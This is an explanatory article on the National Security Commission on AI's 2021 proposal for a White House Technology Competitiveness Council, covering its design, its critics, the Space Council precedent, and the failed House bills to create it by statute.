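# The White House Technology Competitiveness Council proposed by the National Security Commission on AI

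## The commission and the gap it saw in the White House

In March 2021, the US National Security Commission on AI proposed a White House Technology Competitiveness Council, but no President set it up. The Vice President would have chaired the council, and its members would have been Cabinet secretaries and senior White House officials. They would have written a yearly technology strategy for the President and tried to settle disputes between departments over AI and other new technologies.

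The proposal came from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI). Congress created this temporary commission in 2018 through Section 1051 of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal year 2019, the yearly law that sets US defense policy. NSCAI (2020) summarized its task as considering how the United States could develop AI, machine learning "and associated technologies" to meet its security and defense needs. When the appointments to the commission were announced, Inside Defense reported that US officials increasingly worried that China and other competitors would surpass the United States in AI.

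The secretaries of defense and commerce chose some of the 15 members, and Republicans and Democrats in Congress chose the rest, according to The Washington Times (2019). Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, was chair, and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, was vice chair. The other members included Safra Catz, chief executive of Oracle; Andy Jassy, then head of Amazon Web Services; senior scientists from Microsoft and Google; a former member of the Federal Communications Commission; and a researcher from the Jet Propulsion Laboratory. The commission began work in the spring of 2019 and delivered a final report of more than 700 pages on March 1, 2021. It closed that October, and Schmidt founded a think tank to carry on its work.

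### The offices already in place

Presidents run policy through the councils and offices that make up the Executive Office of the President. Five of these are most relevant to the commission's proposal.

| Body | What it does | Legal footing |
|---|---|---|
| National Security Council (NSC) | Advises the President on foreign, military and domestic policy where national security is at stake | Act of Congress, 1947 |
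| National Economic Council (NEC) | Coordinates domestic and international economic policy | Executive order, January 1993 |
| Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) | Advises the President on science and technology and helps coordinate federal research | Act of Congress, 1976 |
| National Science and Technology Council (NSTC) | Brings departments together on science and technology policy, under the OSTP director's supervision | Executive order, November 1993 |
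| Office of Management and Budget (OMB) | Assembles the President's budget and reviews agencies' spending plans | Act of Congress; its forerunner dates from 1921 |

An executive order is a directive from the President to the executive branch. A later President can revoke it, so the NEC and the NSTC last only as long as Presidents want them, while abolishing the NSC, OSTP or OMB would take a new law. A sixth body, the Domestic Policy Council, was also created by a 1993 order. It deals with immigration, education and regulation, all of which affect AI, for example through visas for foreign researchers.

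But a statute doesn't guarantee influence. In NSCAI's *Interim Report and Third Quarter Recommendations* (2020), the commissioners compared the NSC, the NEC and OSTP and judged that only the NSC worked as its mandate described. OSTP also has a statute, but they found its role in national security largely advisory. The three are formally similar. An Assistant to the President, the highest rank of commissioned White House officer, leads each one. Each can call cabinet secretaries to a meeting, often the same ones, and has a staff that prepares the papers but can't give departments orders.

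### Three processes and one President

The same interim report contains the commission's fullest diagnosis, a twelve-page argument about how the White House should organize itself for technology policy. The commissioners argued that the NSC could lead in the early Cold War, when economic and technology policy could take second place to security, and that the NEC could lead after the Cold War, when trade and growth could come first. By 2020 they saw no such order of priority. China was at once a military rival, an economic rival and a large part of the American technology economy, so each of the three offices had a fair claim to run the response. The commissioners called this the "Everything Matters More" problem.

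One of the eight dilemmas the commission listed, for example, was how to keep an American lead in hardware without stifling American chip firms that depend on sales in rivals' markets. By the commission's account, the NSC would lean toward export controls, the NEC toward free trade and the concerns of business, and OSTP toward long-term research. Each office has its own interagency process, the meetings and papers through which departments agree on a position or send a dispute upward. Each process could produce a sensible recommendation that still contradicted the others.

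The commissioners argued that no cabinet department could choose among the three sets of advice, because none covers both foreign and domestic policy broadly enough. The Treasury and Commerce departments cover both only in narrow sectors. In theory, an Assistant to the President could decide on the President's behalf, but few cabinet secretaries would accept the decision. The President and Vice President therefore had to reconcile the advice themselves, and "gadflies" could use the gaps between the processes to lobby the President directly. The commissioners gave 5G mobile networks as an example of a subject that might never reach the President or Vice President.

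The commissioners considered strengthening one of the three existing offices but concluded that none could do the whole job, even with more people and money. The NSC had the largest staff and seventy years of experience coordinating the whole government. But the extra work would overburden its head, technology would be only one of its many responsibilities, and its staff lacked the expertise to weigh domestic economic choices. The commissioners also expected it to give too much weight to military research and to protecting secrets. OSTP had the closest ties to universities and would keep paying attention to basic research, but it had never run day-to-day policy, and federal research money no longer drove new technology as it once had. The NEC understood business and could restrain security arguments, but it had historically favored free trade and light regulation and had no working process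 for bringing cabinet secretaries to a decision. Promoting any one of the offices would also demote the other two.

The commissioners argued mostly from organization charts. They did not trace a particular decision that went wrong because the three processes clashed, and they mentioned 5G only as something that *could* be missed. If the White House already suffers from rival assistants with overlapping jobs, as they argued, a fourth council with a fourth assistant may make the problem worse. They acknowledged the risk of "empire building" when discussing alternatives, and wrote that the council would succeed only if the President was determined to use it.

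In *Trust the Process* (2021), analysts at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, found much the same weaknesses: an NSC that leaned too heavily on military and diplomatic tools, an NEC with an immature policy process, and an OSTP that seldom used its power to convene. Their findings are useful support for the commission's because they interviewed current and former officials from the White House councils and several departments, although they also drew on NSCAI's own analysis. Instead of the commission's proposed council, they recommended a deputy national security advisor for technology who would report to the heads of all three offices. They warned that new organizations and senior posts would be only a small step unless incentives, staffing and accountability also changed.

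### From a list of options to one proposal

The commissioners approved their recommendation for a council on October 8, 2020, less than four weeks before a presidential election. They had already named the council and proposed that the Vice President chair it. In their covering letter, Schmidt and Work asked for a technology council under White House leadership and a technology advisor to lead the strategy.

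At this stage the commissioners preferred the council but said they saw value in a public debate about the alternatives. One was to strengthen the NSC, OSTP or NEC. Another was to appoint a technology envoy, an Assistant to the President who would have no council but could sit in on any White House meeting. The envoy would be free of formal process but would depend entirely on personal access to the President. The commissioners also considered having someone of lower rank run the council from day to day, either an executive secretary who would manage the paperwork for the Vice President or a deputy with simultaneous posts in the NSC, OSTP and NEC. The second option is close to what CNAS recommended six months later. The commissioners wanted a full Assistant to the President because they thought the other Assistants would override anyone of lower rank.

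Schmidt told reporters that the model for the proposed council was the National Space Council, which Vice President Mike Pence then chaired. Defense One's *66 Ways to Beat China in AI* (2020) reported him saying that he had learned as an "amateur in government bureaucracy" that "it really matters how high you are in the organization." Schmidt wanted whoever won the presidential election to be ready to act, according to Breaking Defense (2020), and the final report was due in March to give the next administration time to settle in.

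By January 2021, the commissioners had dropped the alternatives and proposed only the council in NSCAI's *Draft Final Report* (2021). They also renamed the post that would run it from Assistant to the President "for Emerging Technology" to Assistant to the President for Technology Competitiveness, which shifted the emphasis from the technologies to the competition over them. Defense Daily's *AI Commission Begins Deliberating Final Report, Keeps Recommendation For White House Leadership* highlighted the council as a part of the earlier work that the commission had kept.

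The published chapter, NSCAI's *A Strategy for Competition and Cooperation* (2021), has nearly the same wording as the January draft, but adds a sentence defining the strategy's goal as long-term American leadership in technology. Its tone toward the existing offices is softer than in October. In both the October and published versions, the council would fill the gaps between the NEC, NSC and OSTP, link them to OMB and replace none of them. But in October the commissioners had also written that the three "must cede elements of their portfolios," a demand they dropped from the published chapter. A draft executive order accompanying the chapter would require the council to coordinate with the NSC on matters that were mainly about national security and to respect the NSC's authority under existing law. That was a real concession, since much of the argument for a council rested on the difficulty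 of separating security from economics in AI.

Schmidt and Work wrote in *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, at the front of the report, that the country had built the NSC to meet the problems that followed the Second World War and now needed a Technology Competitiveness Council for the problems of AI. The comparison conveys the proposal's ambition but is looser in law. Congress founded the NSC by statute, whereas the commission had drafted an executive order for the council, which would have put it on the same footing as the NEC.

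### Objections to the premise

Defense specialists received the report warmly. Michèle Flournoy, a former undersecretary of defense, called it probably the most important commission report since the one on the September 11 attacks, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers, Experts, Industry Highlight Need for Ethics* (2021). Megan Lamberth and Martijn Rasser of CNAS singled out the council as an important recommendation in Defense One's *A Solid Plan to Compete with China in Artificial Intelligence* (2021).

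Critics outside that circle questioned the report's premise of a contest with China. Jim Naureckas, editor of the media watchdog Fairness and Accuracy in Reporting, told Salon (2021) that it was irresponsible to describe AI development as an arms race, because an arms race follows a different logic from arms control. Salon pointed out that the commissioners had not used that term, though their framing evoked it. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology at Lancaster University, listed six premises that she thought the commissioners had never examined, and Hendrix (2021) interviewed her about the "supposed arms race" in *AI and National Security*. *National Security AI Commission Recommends Ramping Up a Military Tech Race*, published in The Nation, attacked the commission for rejecting a ban on AI-enabled weapons on the ground that China and Russia could not be trusted to comply. That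 complaint concerns the report's chapters on warfare and has little bearing on a coordinating council.

The wider objection weakens some parts of the case for the council more than others. Security, economic and science officials would disagree about AI even if China had no AI industry, and the commissioners wrote in 2020 that the problem was not specific to one country. The rivalry with China matters more to the argument that the council was urgent and needed a high rank. Schmidt wanted the Vice President in charge because he thought competitiveness would define the era, and a reader who doubts that has less reason to prefer a new council to a better-run NSC or OSTP.

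The commissioners limited what they were asking for. They wrote that they were "not calling for a state-directed economy, a five-year plan," or a Chinese-style fusion of civilian and military technology. They also held that the United States could compete without ending joint AI research with China or cutting off all technology trade. Klein led her news story, *US must face artificial intelligence competition from China*, with that point. In the January draft, the commissioners warned that a broad break would deprive American universities and companies of scarce talent, efficient supply chains and access to markets. The chapter proposing the council also proposes a regular high-level dialogue with China on science and technology. These passages address the charge that the commission wanted to copy Beijing or isolate it, but not Naureckas's objection to treating AI as a race at all.

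The other criticism concerned the commission's membership. Its 15 members included people from Oracle, Microsoft, Google and Amazon Web Services. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, objected in *Playing Both Sides* that such companies regularly compete for defense contracts and stood to profit. VentureBeat's *Tech leaders highlight military AI and 5G investments they call essential* had made a similar observation about the commission's earlier work. According to Defense One's *US Unprepared for AI Competition with China, Commission Finds*, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft replied that the commission had consulted academics and civil society groups, and that he had abstained from work on recommendations about the government's relations with the private sector.

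EPIC also sued the commission over secrecy. EPIC noted that the commission held none of its plenary or working group meetings in public during its first year, and in June 2020 a federal judge ordered it to open its meetings and records. NSCAI's *Preface* cites five public sessions and more than 2,500 pages of released material as proof of the commission's openness, but doesn't mention the order. The complaint applies less to the council proposal than to the commission's earlier work, because the members voted on the October 2020 recommendations in a public online session.

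The conflict-of-interest complaint bears more directly on the council. A council that helped decide export controls, subsidies and research priorities would have dealt daily with matters worth a great deal to the commissioners' employers. In 2020 the commissioners also said that the Assistant running it should have "strong ties to the private sector technology community." When Defense One reported that requirement, it noted that the Obama and Trump administrations had both been criticized for their closeness to Silicon Valley.

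## How the council would have worked

The commission's final report came with a draft executive order that a President could have signed without waiting for Congress. The draft sets out the council in six sections, and its opening closely follows President George H. W. Bush's 1989 order creating the National Space Council. Bush's order, as quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *The National Space Council* (2016), promised "a coordinated process for developing" space policy and strategy "and for monitoring its implementation." The commission's draft uses the same phrases for technology.

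### Members, chair and staff

The council would have had at least 16 members, with the Vice President as chair. The secretaries of State, Treasury, Defense, Commerce, Energy and Homeland Security would have sat on it, along with the Attorney General, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the OMB director and the US Trade Representative. The other five members would have been the Assistants to the President for national security, economic policy, domestic policy, and science and technology, plus the new Assistant for Technology Competitiveness. The Vice President could have added the heads of other agencies and more White House officials.

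The draft order added the attorney general, the energy secretary, the domestic policy adviser and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs to the members NSCAI had listed in its October 2020 report, and dropped the White House chief of staff and the Director of National Intelligence. Leaving out the intelligence director looks odd, since the council would have had to judge foreign competitors' technology and recommend counterintelligence measures. The 2017 White House order that revived the Space Council gave the intelligence director a seat.

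Any member could have sent a senior full-time official in their place. This is sensible and convenient, but it can weaken a council. During the Reagan administration, a group led by the National Security Council coordinated space policy, and the Congressional Research Service reports complaints that high-ranking officials rarely attended and sent people who couldn't make commitments for their departments.

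As chair, the Vice President would have called meetings, set the agenda, authorized committees and working groups, and brought the council's recommendations to the President. The Assistant could have called and run meetings at the Vice President's direction. Agency heads would have had to supply information and help on request, "as appropriate and to the extent permitted by law."

The Vice President would have controlled the council's agenda. NSCAI considered this the main source of influence for anyone below the President, because whoever frames the question and drafts the options has a large say in the answer. The commissioners had written in October 2020 that a Vice President can direct cabinet secretaries to act, but the draft order contains no such authority.

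The Assistant would have headed the staff. The commissioners' draft left its size open, but in 2020 they had described two versions. With fewer than five people, the Assistant could handle the paperwork and prepare meetings while the NSC, NEC and OSTP staffs did most of the work. With a larger staff, still under 15, the Assistant could convene departments, commission independent analysis and follow up on decisions. The White House Office of Administration would have supplied people and money within the limits of Congress's appropriations, and member agencies would have lent more.

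The order would also have created an Advisory Committee on Technology Competitiveness, made up of the Assistant and up to 16 others appointed by the President, including people from outside the federal government. They would have worked unpaid, apart from travel expenses, and written only for the council. The Assistant and one outside member would have led the committee together. The draft has no conflict-of-interest rules for these advisers and leaves such conflicts to general federal ethics law.

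The committee would have lapsed after two years unless the President extended it, and the Space Council's experience suggests that this was a tight schedule. Bush's order of April 1989 provided for a similar board of private citizens, but the board only became active in mid-1992, more than a year after a two-year term would have ended. It issued three reports before the administration ended.

### The functions and the strategy

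The council would have had five functions. It would have advised the President on technology competitiveness, written the National Technology Strategy and overseen its implementation, and served as a forum for weighing security, economic and technological interests. It would also have coordinated departments' policies so that measures to promote and to protect American technology supported each other. Finally, it would have worked with the OMB director to "synchronize budgets and strategies."

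The strategy was to be the council's main product. The members would have sent it to the President within a year of the order and every year after. The commissioners required it to include nine elements, which fall into five groups.

| Group | What the strategy had to contain |
|---|---|
| Assessment | How well the government was preserving US leadership and keeping rivals from exploiting advanced technology; a review of existing policy and long-range goals; technology trends and the position of US sectors against competitors; the sectors most critical to long-term resilience |
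| Promotion | Domestic incentives, including for expensive sectors that national security requires; research priorities, and funding for research that companies neglect |
| Protection | Export controls, counterintelligence, and investment screening, meaning government review of foreign investment in sensitive companies |
| Talent | Programs to increase US talent in critical technologies and help the government recruit and keep skilled people |
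| Alliances | International partnerships for joint research, new markets and an international environment that favors US values and interests |

Most of these elements come from a list of ten "missions" that NSCAI drew up in 2020. That list included attracting the best foreign talent as well as training Americans, but the talent element in the draft order mentions only US talent and federal hiring. The council could still have taken up visas, since the homeland security secretary and the domestic policy adviser would have been members, but the order would not have required it to.

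In the final report's chapter on the council, NSCAI also expected parts of the strategy to need matching state plans for AI research, commerce and education, which the order does not mention. State officials could have joined the advisory committee but not the council.

The council would not have had to publish the strategy or send it to Congress. The commissioners did not specify how to tell whether the strategy was working, beyond a general duty to assess the government's efforts. The CNAS analysts put more weight on evaluation. They cited Richard Fontaine and Shawn Brimley's warning that a national strategy may have no more effect than a "really long speech." To avoid that, they wanted regular checks on whether agencies were carrying out the strategy, using the right policy tools, and getting the intended results.

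### The limits on its power

The council would have had to synchronize budgets without controlling any of them. The draft order preserves the OMB director's existing functions regarding budgetary, administrative and legislative proposals. If the strategy called for more chip research and the Energy Department requested less funding for it, the council could have urged OMB to raise the amount, but the director could have declined. One element of the strategy mentions "directing funding" to gaps in research, but Congress would still have had to appropriate the money. In 2020 Breaking Defense fairly described the council's role under such a draft as keeping up pressure on the Pentagon and other agencies to fund changes.

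CNAS proposed a firmer arrangement, in which a deputy national security advisor for technology and the OMB director would jointly sign yearly budget guidance to the agencies and review their proposals against it. The OMB director would still have a veto in practice, but before writing their budgets, agencies would know what both officials expected.

Departments would have kept their powers. The commissioners wrote that the council "shall not interfere with existing lines of authority," so the commerce secretary, for example, would have continued to issue export rules. The duty to coordinate with the NSC, through a deputy national security advisor, would have covered matters "relating primarily to national security," but the proposed order has no test for deciding which matters those are, and many disputes over AI could qualify.

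Some of these limits were unavoidable, because a President can't use an executive order to take away powers that Congress has given a department. The commissioners had more freedom over how to handle disagreements, but their draft has no voting rule, deadline or procedure for escalating a dispute. The Vice President would have reported to the President on the council's activities and recommendations, presumably including the disputes it couldn't settle. The commissioners had written in 2020 that the council's leaders should prevent "end-runs to the President," but under the order a cabinet secretary who lost an argument could still have gone directly to the President.

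### An illustration: limiting chip exports

Suppose that in 2021 Defense Department officials had asked for a ban on selling a class of advanced AI chips to China. The ban would have protected an American security lead, but US chip designers would have lost revenue that helps pay for their next generation of products.

Under the 2021 arrangements, the NSC staff would probably take up the request first. They would call in officials from Defense, State and Commerce and send an options paper through the departments' deputies to the cabinet secretaries. The chip companies would take their case to the NEC, whose staff would prepare a separate paper on lost sales and investment. OSTP might warn about the effect on research. Several of the same secretaries would discuss the ban in separate meetings that addressed different questions. If the NSC recommended the ban and the NEC opposed it, neither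 could overrule the other, and the President would receive two recommendations based on different assumptions.

Commerce Department officials, who write the export rules, might do little. CNAS pointed to their slow implementation of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which was supposed to focus controls on emerging and "foundational" technologies. The Biden administration had by then given one official posts in both the NSC and OSTP, which might have helped to coordinate security and research advice. But CNAS noted that the White House had not yet defined the job's responsibilities, and urged it to include economic security among them.

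With the council in place, the Assistant would put the ban on its agenda and have the staff write one paper for everyone. The paper could compare a full ban with a limit on only the fastest chips, a ban that allied governments would join, and a ban paired with subsidies to replace the lost revenue. The officials responsible for export rules, trade talks and the President's budget would all attend the meeting, so they could put such a package together. They could also use the latest yearly strategy, which would set out an agreed view of how much in lost sales the country should accept for a longer lead.

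If the members agreed, the commerce secretary would issue the rule and OMB would put the subsidies in the President's budget request. If they disagreed, the Vice President would take the dispute to the President. The President would still have to decide, but between options that the departments had compared on the same terms, which is a real but modest improvement. The national security advisor could also object at the outset that a ban on chips for a military rival is primarily a security matter. The council would then have to settle who should handle the case before it could discuss the chips.

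### The charge of duplication

The council might have repeated the work of the NSC, the NEC and the NSTC, since it would have had largely the same members. NSCAI acknowledged the overlap in membership but said that the three bodies would stay in place, and that the council would give their members somewhere to reconcile competing priorities and would raise technology "from a technical to a strategic level."

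NSCAI had made a better argument in October 2020, when it wrote that if one White House office tries to coordinate something that another regards as its core business, the second office will ignore the first. By this reasoning, the NEC's staff would never accept the NSC's lead on trade, and the NSC's staff would never accept the NEC's lead on export controls, whereas a new council would belong to neither office.

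National Security Council officials who would ignore the National Economic Council on export controls could also ignore a council with a handful of staff and no statute behind it. A staff of under five would duplicate very little of the work of existing offices, but it would depend on papers from the three offices whose biases the commission complained about. A larger staff could write its own papers, but it would then compete with those offices.

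The CNAS analysts preferred a deputy national security advisor to a new council. The deputy advisor would have led a Technology Competition Coordination Office inside the Executive Office of the President, serving the NSC, the NEC and OSTP. Its staff would have come from various agencies and from outside government. The office would have had separate teams for promoting American technology, protecting it, working with allies, overseeing particular technologies, and planning. Disputes would have gone to the departments' deputies and then, in most cases, to cabinet secretaries meeting as the NSC, though the deputy advisor could have sent some to the NEC or OSTP. In the CNAS analysts' sample process, the President approves the finished strategy at an NSC meeting.

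This design avoids another cabinet-level council, but the person running it would have three bosses, all of higher rank. Most of the hard decisions would also go to the NSC, which both CNAS and the commission thought leaned too far toward military concerns. The CNAS analysts also saw a risk of "hiving off" technology into a field of its own with a narrow set of participants. That risk is at least as great with a separate council under the Vice President. The analysts wanted the existing councils to involve technology, trade and economic officials from the start, not just for final approval.

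### The Vice President and the Space Council's record

CNAS also wrote that the best process for any President is the one the President actually uses. A council under the Vice President therefore depends on both the President and the Vice President. NSCAI recognized part of this difficulty, writing that chairing the council would require a more substantial executive role than many Vice Presidents have played, since many prefer to act as counselor and surrogate. The history of the Space Council, which NSCAI used as its model, shows how much this can matter.

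Congress created the National Aeronautics and Space Council, the predecessor of the National Space Council, in 1958 with the President as chair. Eisenhower made little use of it and recommended abolishing it. Kennedy kept it and put Vice President Lyndon Johnson in charge. In 1961, after the Soviet Union launched the first human into space, the council wrote an influential memorandum calling for a crewed Moon landing. It never had the same influence again. According to the Congressional Research Service, Kennedy was close to his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, and the head of NASA, James Webb, and relied on them instead. During Johnson's presidency, Vice President Hubert Humphrey appears to have had little interest in space, and the council was largely inactive. The Nixon administration disbanded it in 1973.

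Dan Quayle, who chaired the new Space Council from 1989 to 1993, took the job seriously and assembled an activist staff, according to Sky & Telescope. The staff were the main force behind Bush's plan to return to the Moon and go on to Mars, and in 1991 they persuaded Bush and Quayle to replace the head of NASA. Senior NASA officials resented their interventions. But the space policy expert John Logsdon, who had served on the council's advisory board, found no evidence that the staff were as active in military space. Keith Hall, an assistant secretary of the Air Force, told Congress in 1998 that the council had provided a forum for discussion but had not solved the fundamental problem that each agency had its own funding and jurisdiction.

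Hall's complaint suggests that a technology council would have struggled. Quayle's staff had the most effect on a single civilian agency, NASA, and the least on the Pentagon. The Technology Competitiveness Council would have had no equivalent of NASA to press, and would have needed several large departments, including Defense, to act together, each with its own budget and legal powers.

President Clinton let the Space Council lapse in 1993, which Sky & Telescope attributed more to a wish for change than to any judgment of the council's value. Barack Obama promised to restore it, then decided that the NSC and OSTP could do the coordinating. Donald Trump revived it in 2017 with Mike Pence as chair. Defense One's *Who's in Charge of US Space Policy?* (2022) called Pence a "self-professed space nerd." Under him, the council produced policies on subjects from commercial regulation to nuclear power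 in space, and SpaceNews concluded that it could be an effective way to coordinate rather than another layer of bureaucracy.

The National Space Council met eight times under Mike Pence but only three times under Kamala Harris, according to The Washington Times (2025). Defense One reported in 2022 that space professionals worried it was giving up its defense role. Meeting counts are a crude measure, and Pence and Harris served Presidents with different priorities, but the council's level of activity differed even though the Vice President chaired it both times. Before either of them took over, the Congressional Research Service had suggested that a chair's effectiveness might depend less on title than on personal interest and closeness to the President. The Aerospace Corporation (2018) described a space council as either a boon or "a wasteful exercise," depending on how well it worked.

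One response is to have someone else chair the council. In 2008 the Allard Commission, a military space panel that Congress had requested, recommended reviving the Space Council under the national security advisor. A later analysis argued that this would move space policy closer to the President's inner circle. For technology, though, putting the national security advisor in charge would have brought back the bias toward security that NSCAI wanted its council to correct.

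President Trump revived the Space Council in 2017, then suspended it in his second term. Early in that term, The Space Review noted that Vice President JD Vance had said nothing about continuing it, although SpacePolicyOnline's *A Second Trump National Space Council Would Be Busy* reported plans to keep it with Vance as chair. In December 2025, Trump revoked the 2021 order that had continued the council, and OSTP took the lead in coordinating space policy, according to ISS Tracker's *OSTP taking on space policy coordination work in place of National Space Council*. Congress had authorized the council by law in 1988, but the law did not prevent this suspension or the council's inactivity from 1993 to 2017.

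## The attempts to create the council by law

President Biden never signed the commission's draft order, which would have created the council. Between September 2021 and June 2022, members of the House of Representatives wrote three proposals to create it by law instead.

### What a statute could add

An act of Congress would have kept a later President from abolishing the council alone. The drawback is that a President who wanted different members or a different chair would also have had to ask Congress.

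A statute could also have given the council a stronger claim to funding. Congress usually authorizes a program first, often up to a stated sum, and then provides the money in a separate appropriations law. The yearly defense bill is an authorization bill, as National Law Review explains. If Congress had authorized, say, $5 million a year for the council's staff, the appropriations committees could still have provided less or nothing, but the Vice President could have cited a figure in law, which no executive order could supply.

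Congress could also have demanded to see the yearly technology strategy, which would have helped it judge whether the council was working. But no law can make a President take a council's advice. The Vice President could hold every meeting and deliver every document the law required while the President settled the important questions with the national security advisor and a few trusted aides.

### Three texts in ten months

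Representative Van Taylor, a Texas Republican, made the first attempt in September 2021, six months after the commission's final report. He proposed the council as an amendment to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal year 2022. Members of Congress regard the NDAA as a bill that has to pass, so they routinely try to attach measures that have little to do with defense. One proposed floor amendment to that year's bill, for example, would have let banks serve cannabis businesses that are legal under state law.

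Other recommendations from the commission were already advancing as part of the same bill. Vote Smart's *Langevin Stefanik Amendments on Artificial Intelligence and National Security Clear Key Committee* describes measures to do with the Pentagon's AI workforce and getting commercial technology to the armed forces. Those measures concerned the Defense Department, whereas Taylor's proposal would have reorganized the White House.

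The next attempt was a separate bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *H. R. 8027* (2022). Don Bacon, a Nebraska Republican, introduced it on June 13, 2022, with Republican Scott Franklin of Florida and Democrats Conor Lamb of Pennsylvania and Salud Carbajal of California. The House referred it to the Committee on Science, Space, and Technology.

Bacon argued that the country "cannot afford to remain stagnant" while foreign rivals tried to overtake it through intellectual theft, control of electronics supply chains and advances in AI, as Courtney Albon reported for the defense news site C4ISRNET. He also expected the council to foster innovation between the government and private companies. He said in Ripon Advance's *Bacon sponsors bill establishing Executive Branch-level tech council* that the council would help the country defend itself and its businesses.

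These are reasons to want a technology strategy, but they don't explain why OSTP or the NSC couldn't write it. A summary by Bacon's staff came closer to the commission's reasoning, describing a council that would align policy and budgets with the strategy and consider research, commercial interests and national security together.

Bacon tried again within weeks. On June 28, 2022, the House Rules Committee invited members to submit amendments to the next defense bill by July 5, according to its *Announcements 117th Congress* (2022). Bacon's proposal, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 117-54* (2022), dated June 30, repeats H.R. 8027 almost word for word, including a drafting error. The clause that sets a one-year deadline for the first strategy assigns the work to a "National Technology Council," which neither text creates. The meaning is still clear because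 the clause cites the right section of the law.

### What the House texts changed

The House texts kept the core of the commission's draft order: the Vice President as chair, the same members, the five functions and the nine elements of the National Technology Strategy. They also kept the loosely defined duty to coordinate with the NSC on security matters. Albon reported that the strategy would compare US industries with those of China and Russia, but the bill refers to "strategic competitors" without naming any country.

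H.R. 8027 would have added the council to the 1976 law that created OSTP. That is an odd place for a body meant to connect OSTP with the NSC and the NEC, although the bill would not have put the council under OSTP's director.

The House texts left out the advisory committee. This removed one possible source of the conflicts of interest that had worried critics of the commission, but it also removed the council's only formal channel to people outside the federal government. Bacon promoted the council as a way to foster innovation with the private sector, yet his bill gave companies and universities no seat on it and no regular way to advise it.

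The House texts also omitted the draft order's clauses protecting departments' lines of authority and the OMB director's role in the budget. Such clauses matter more in a statute than in an executive order because Congress can move powers it has given a department. Without them, a Vice President might have argued that the duty to oversee the strategy's implementation included a right to direct the Commerce Department's export rules.

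That argument would probably have failed, because courts are reluctant to read a later law as overriding an earlier one by implication, and the bill describes the council's work as recommending, coordinating and consulting. But the clauses would have prevented the dispute, so departments protective of their powers had some reason to want them.

Three smaller changes affected how the council would have run:

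- The draft order let any member send a senior official instead. The House texts mention such designees only for committees and working groups, which might have encouraged cabinet secretaries to attend in person.
- Under the draft order, the Assistant to the President for Technology Competitiveness could have called and run meetings at the Vice President's direction. The House texts gave both tasks to the Vice President, so the council would have depended even more on that person's interest.
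- Agency heads would have had to give the council any information the Vice President requested for its work, without the qualifications in the draft order.

H.R. 8027 lists the Assistant as a member of the council and head of the staff. Contrary to Albon's report that the bill would create the Assistant's office, no clause establishes the job or requires the President to fill it. A President can give a White House aide that title without a new law, so the omission would have mattered little if the President wanted to fill the post. Otherwise, the staff could have been left without a head.

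The sponsors used few of the advantages that a statute offers. They authorized no specific sum and made the council's support "subject to the availability of appropriations." The council would have sent its strategy to the President each year but would not have had to give it to Congress or publish it. Compared with an executive order, the legislation would mainly have made the council permanent and legally required agencies to cooperate.

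The bill also left open how the council's strategy would fit with other strategies. In June 2022 the Defense Department was writing its own science and technology strategy under Heidi Shyu, the undersecretary for research and engineering. One of Representative Jim Langevin's amendments, described in the Vote Smart release, would have put that strategy on a four-year cycle, while the council would have written a new strategy every year.

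### How the attempts ended

House members usually can't bring amendments to the defense bill straight to a vote. The House takes up the bill under a "structured rule," which limits amendments to those the Rules Committee lists in a report. The committee works with the majority party's leaders and the committees responsible for the subject, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Offering an Amendment on the House Floor Under a Structured Rule*.

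For the fiscal 2022 bill, the House Rules Committee (2021) set a deadline of September 14, 2021, for submitting amendments. It then cleared 476 of the 860 proposed amendments for the floor. Taylor's proposal did not lead to a council, whether it failed at this stage or later. If it had, Bacon would not have needed to introduce his bill the following June.

Amendments faced more competition in 2022, when members proposed 1,213, according to *House Aims to Complete its NDAA This Week*, a report from the National Guard Association of the United States. The Rules Committee allowed more than 600. *Amendments to H.R. 7900*, a list compiled by the House Republican Cloakroom, the party's floor staff, includes two by Bacon, but not the council amendment. One concerned a 1997 agreement between NATO and Russia, and the other an Air Force program that buys commercial weather data. The numbers on the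 list match those in the Congressional Record's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2023* (2022), which come from the Rules Committee's report, so the committee did not allow a vote on the council.

The list covers only the amendments that the committee allowed and gives no reasons for leaving out the others, but it makes some explanations less likely. The committee was not excluding the bill's sponsors, because all four had other amendments on the list. It also allowed an amendment about the White House, in which Carbajal proposed banning the Executive Office of the President from displaying flowers grown abroad. Other amendments on the list would have created an interagency council on critical infrastructure cybersecurity, another on global health security, and a presidential working group on semiconductor supply chains. These bodies had narrower tasks than the Technology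 Competitiveness Council, but that difference alone doesn't show why the committee turned down Bacon's amendment.

H.R. 8027 went no further than the science committee. *To establish within the Executive Office of the President a Technology Competitiveness* (2022), a tracker entry from the American Institute of Physics, lists the bill's introduction as the only action and lists one Republican and two Democratic cosponsors. The same number had joined Bacon on the first day, which suggests that the bill attracted little further support. The bill expired with that Congress in January 2023.

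The bill's record does not show why it failed. Most House bills never leave committee, often without a hearing or a vote, so the failure is weak evidence that anyone opposed the council. Congress was interested in technology strategy that year and told OSTP to write a strategy for science and technology.

### A council that Congress had already ordered

Since August 2007, a similar provision of the US Code, reproduced in OpenJurist's *15 USC 3718*, has required the President to establish a President's Council on Innovation and Competitiveness. It is more demanding than H.R. 8027 in several respects.

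| | 2007 law | H.R. 8027 |
|---|---|---|
| Chair | Secretary of Commerce | Vice President |
| Meetings | Twice a year, the first within six months | When the Vice President calls them |
| Main document | Innovation agenda within a year, updated at least every two years | Technology strategy within a year, then yearly |
| Recipients | President and Congress | President |
| Outside advisers | 50, chosen from a list by the National Academy of Sciences | None |
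| Measuring progress | Metrics and a yearly progress report | A general assessment within the strategy |

The 2007 council was to monitor how agencies carried out policies on research funding, taxation, immigration, trade and education, and advise the President on where federal money should go. Its chair had to ensure coordination with the NEC, the NSC and the NSTC. The yearly report would have shown members of Congress whether the council was doing its work. H.R. 8027 would not have given them this information.

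The last clause of the 2007 law weakens the requirement to create a council by letting the President assign the whole job to an existing one, regardless of the rules on who must belong to it or lead it. A President could therefore comply without creating a new body or giving the commerce secretary a new role. H.R. 8027 had no such clause, so it was stricter about setting up a council, though it required less checking of the council's work.

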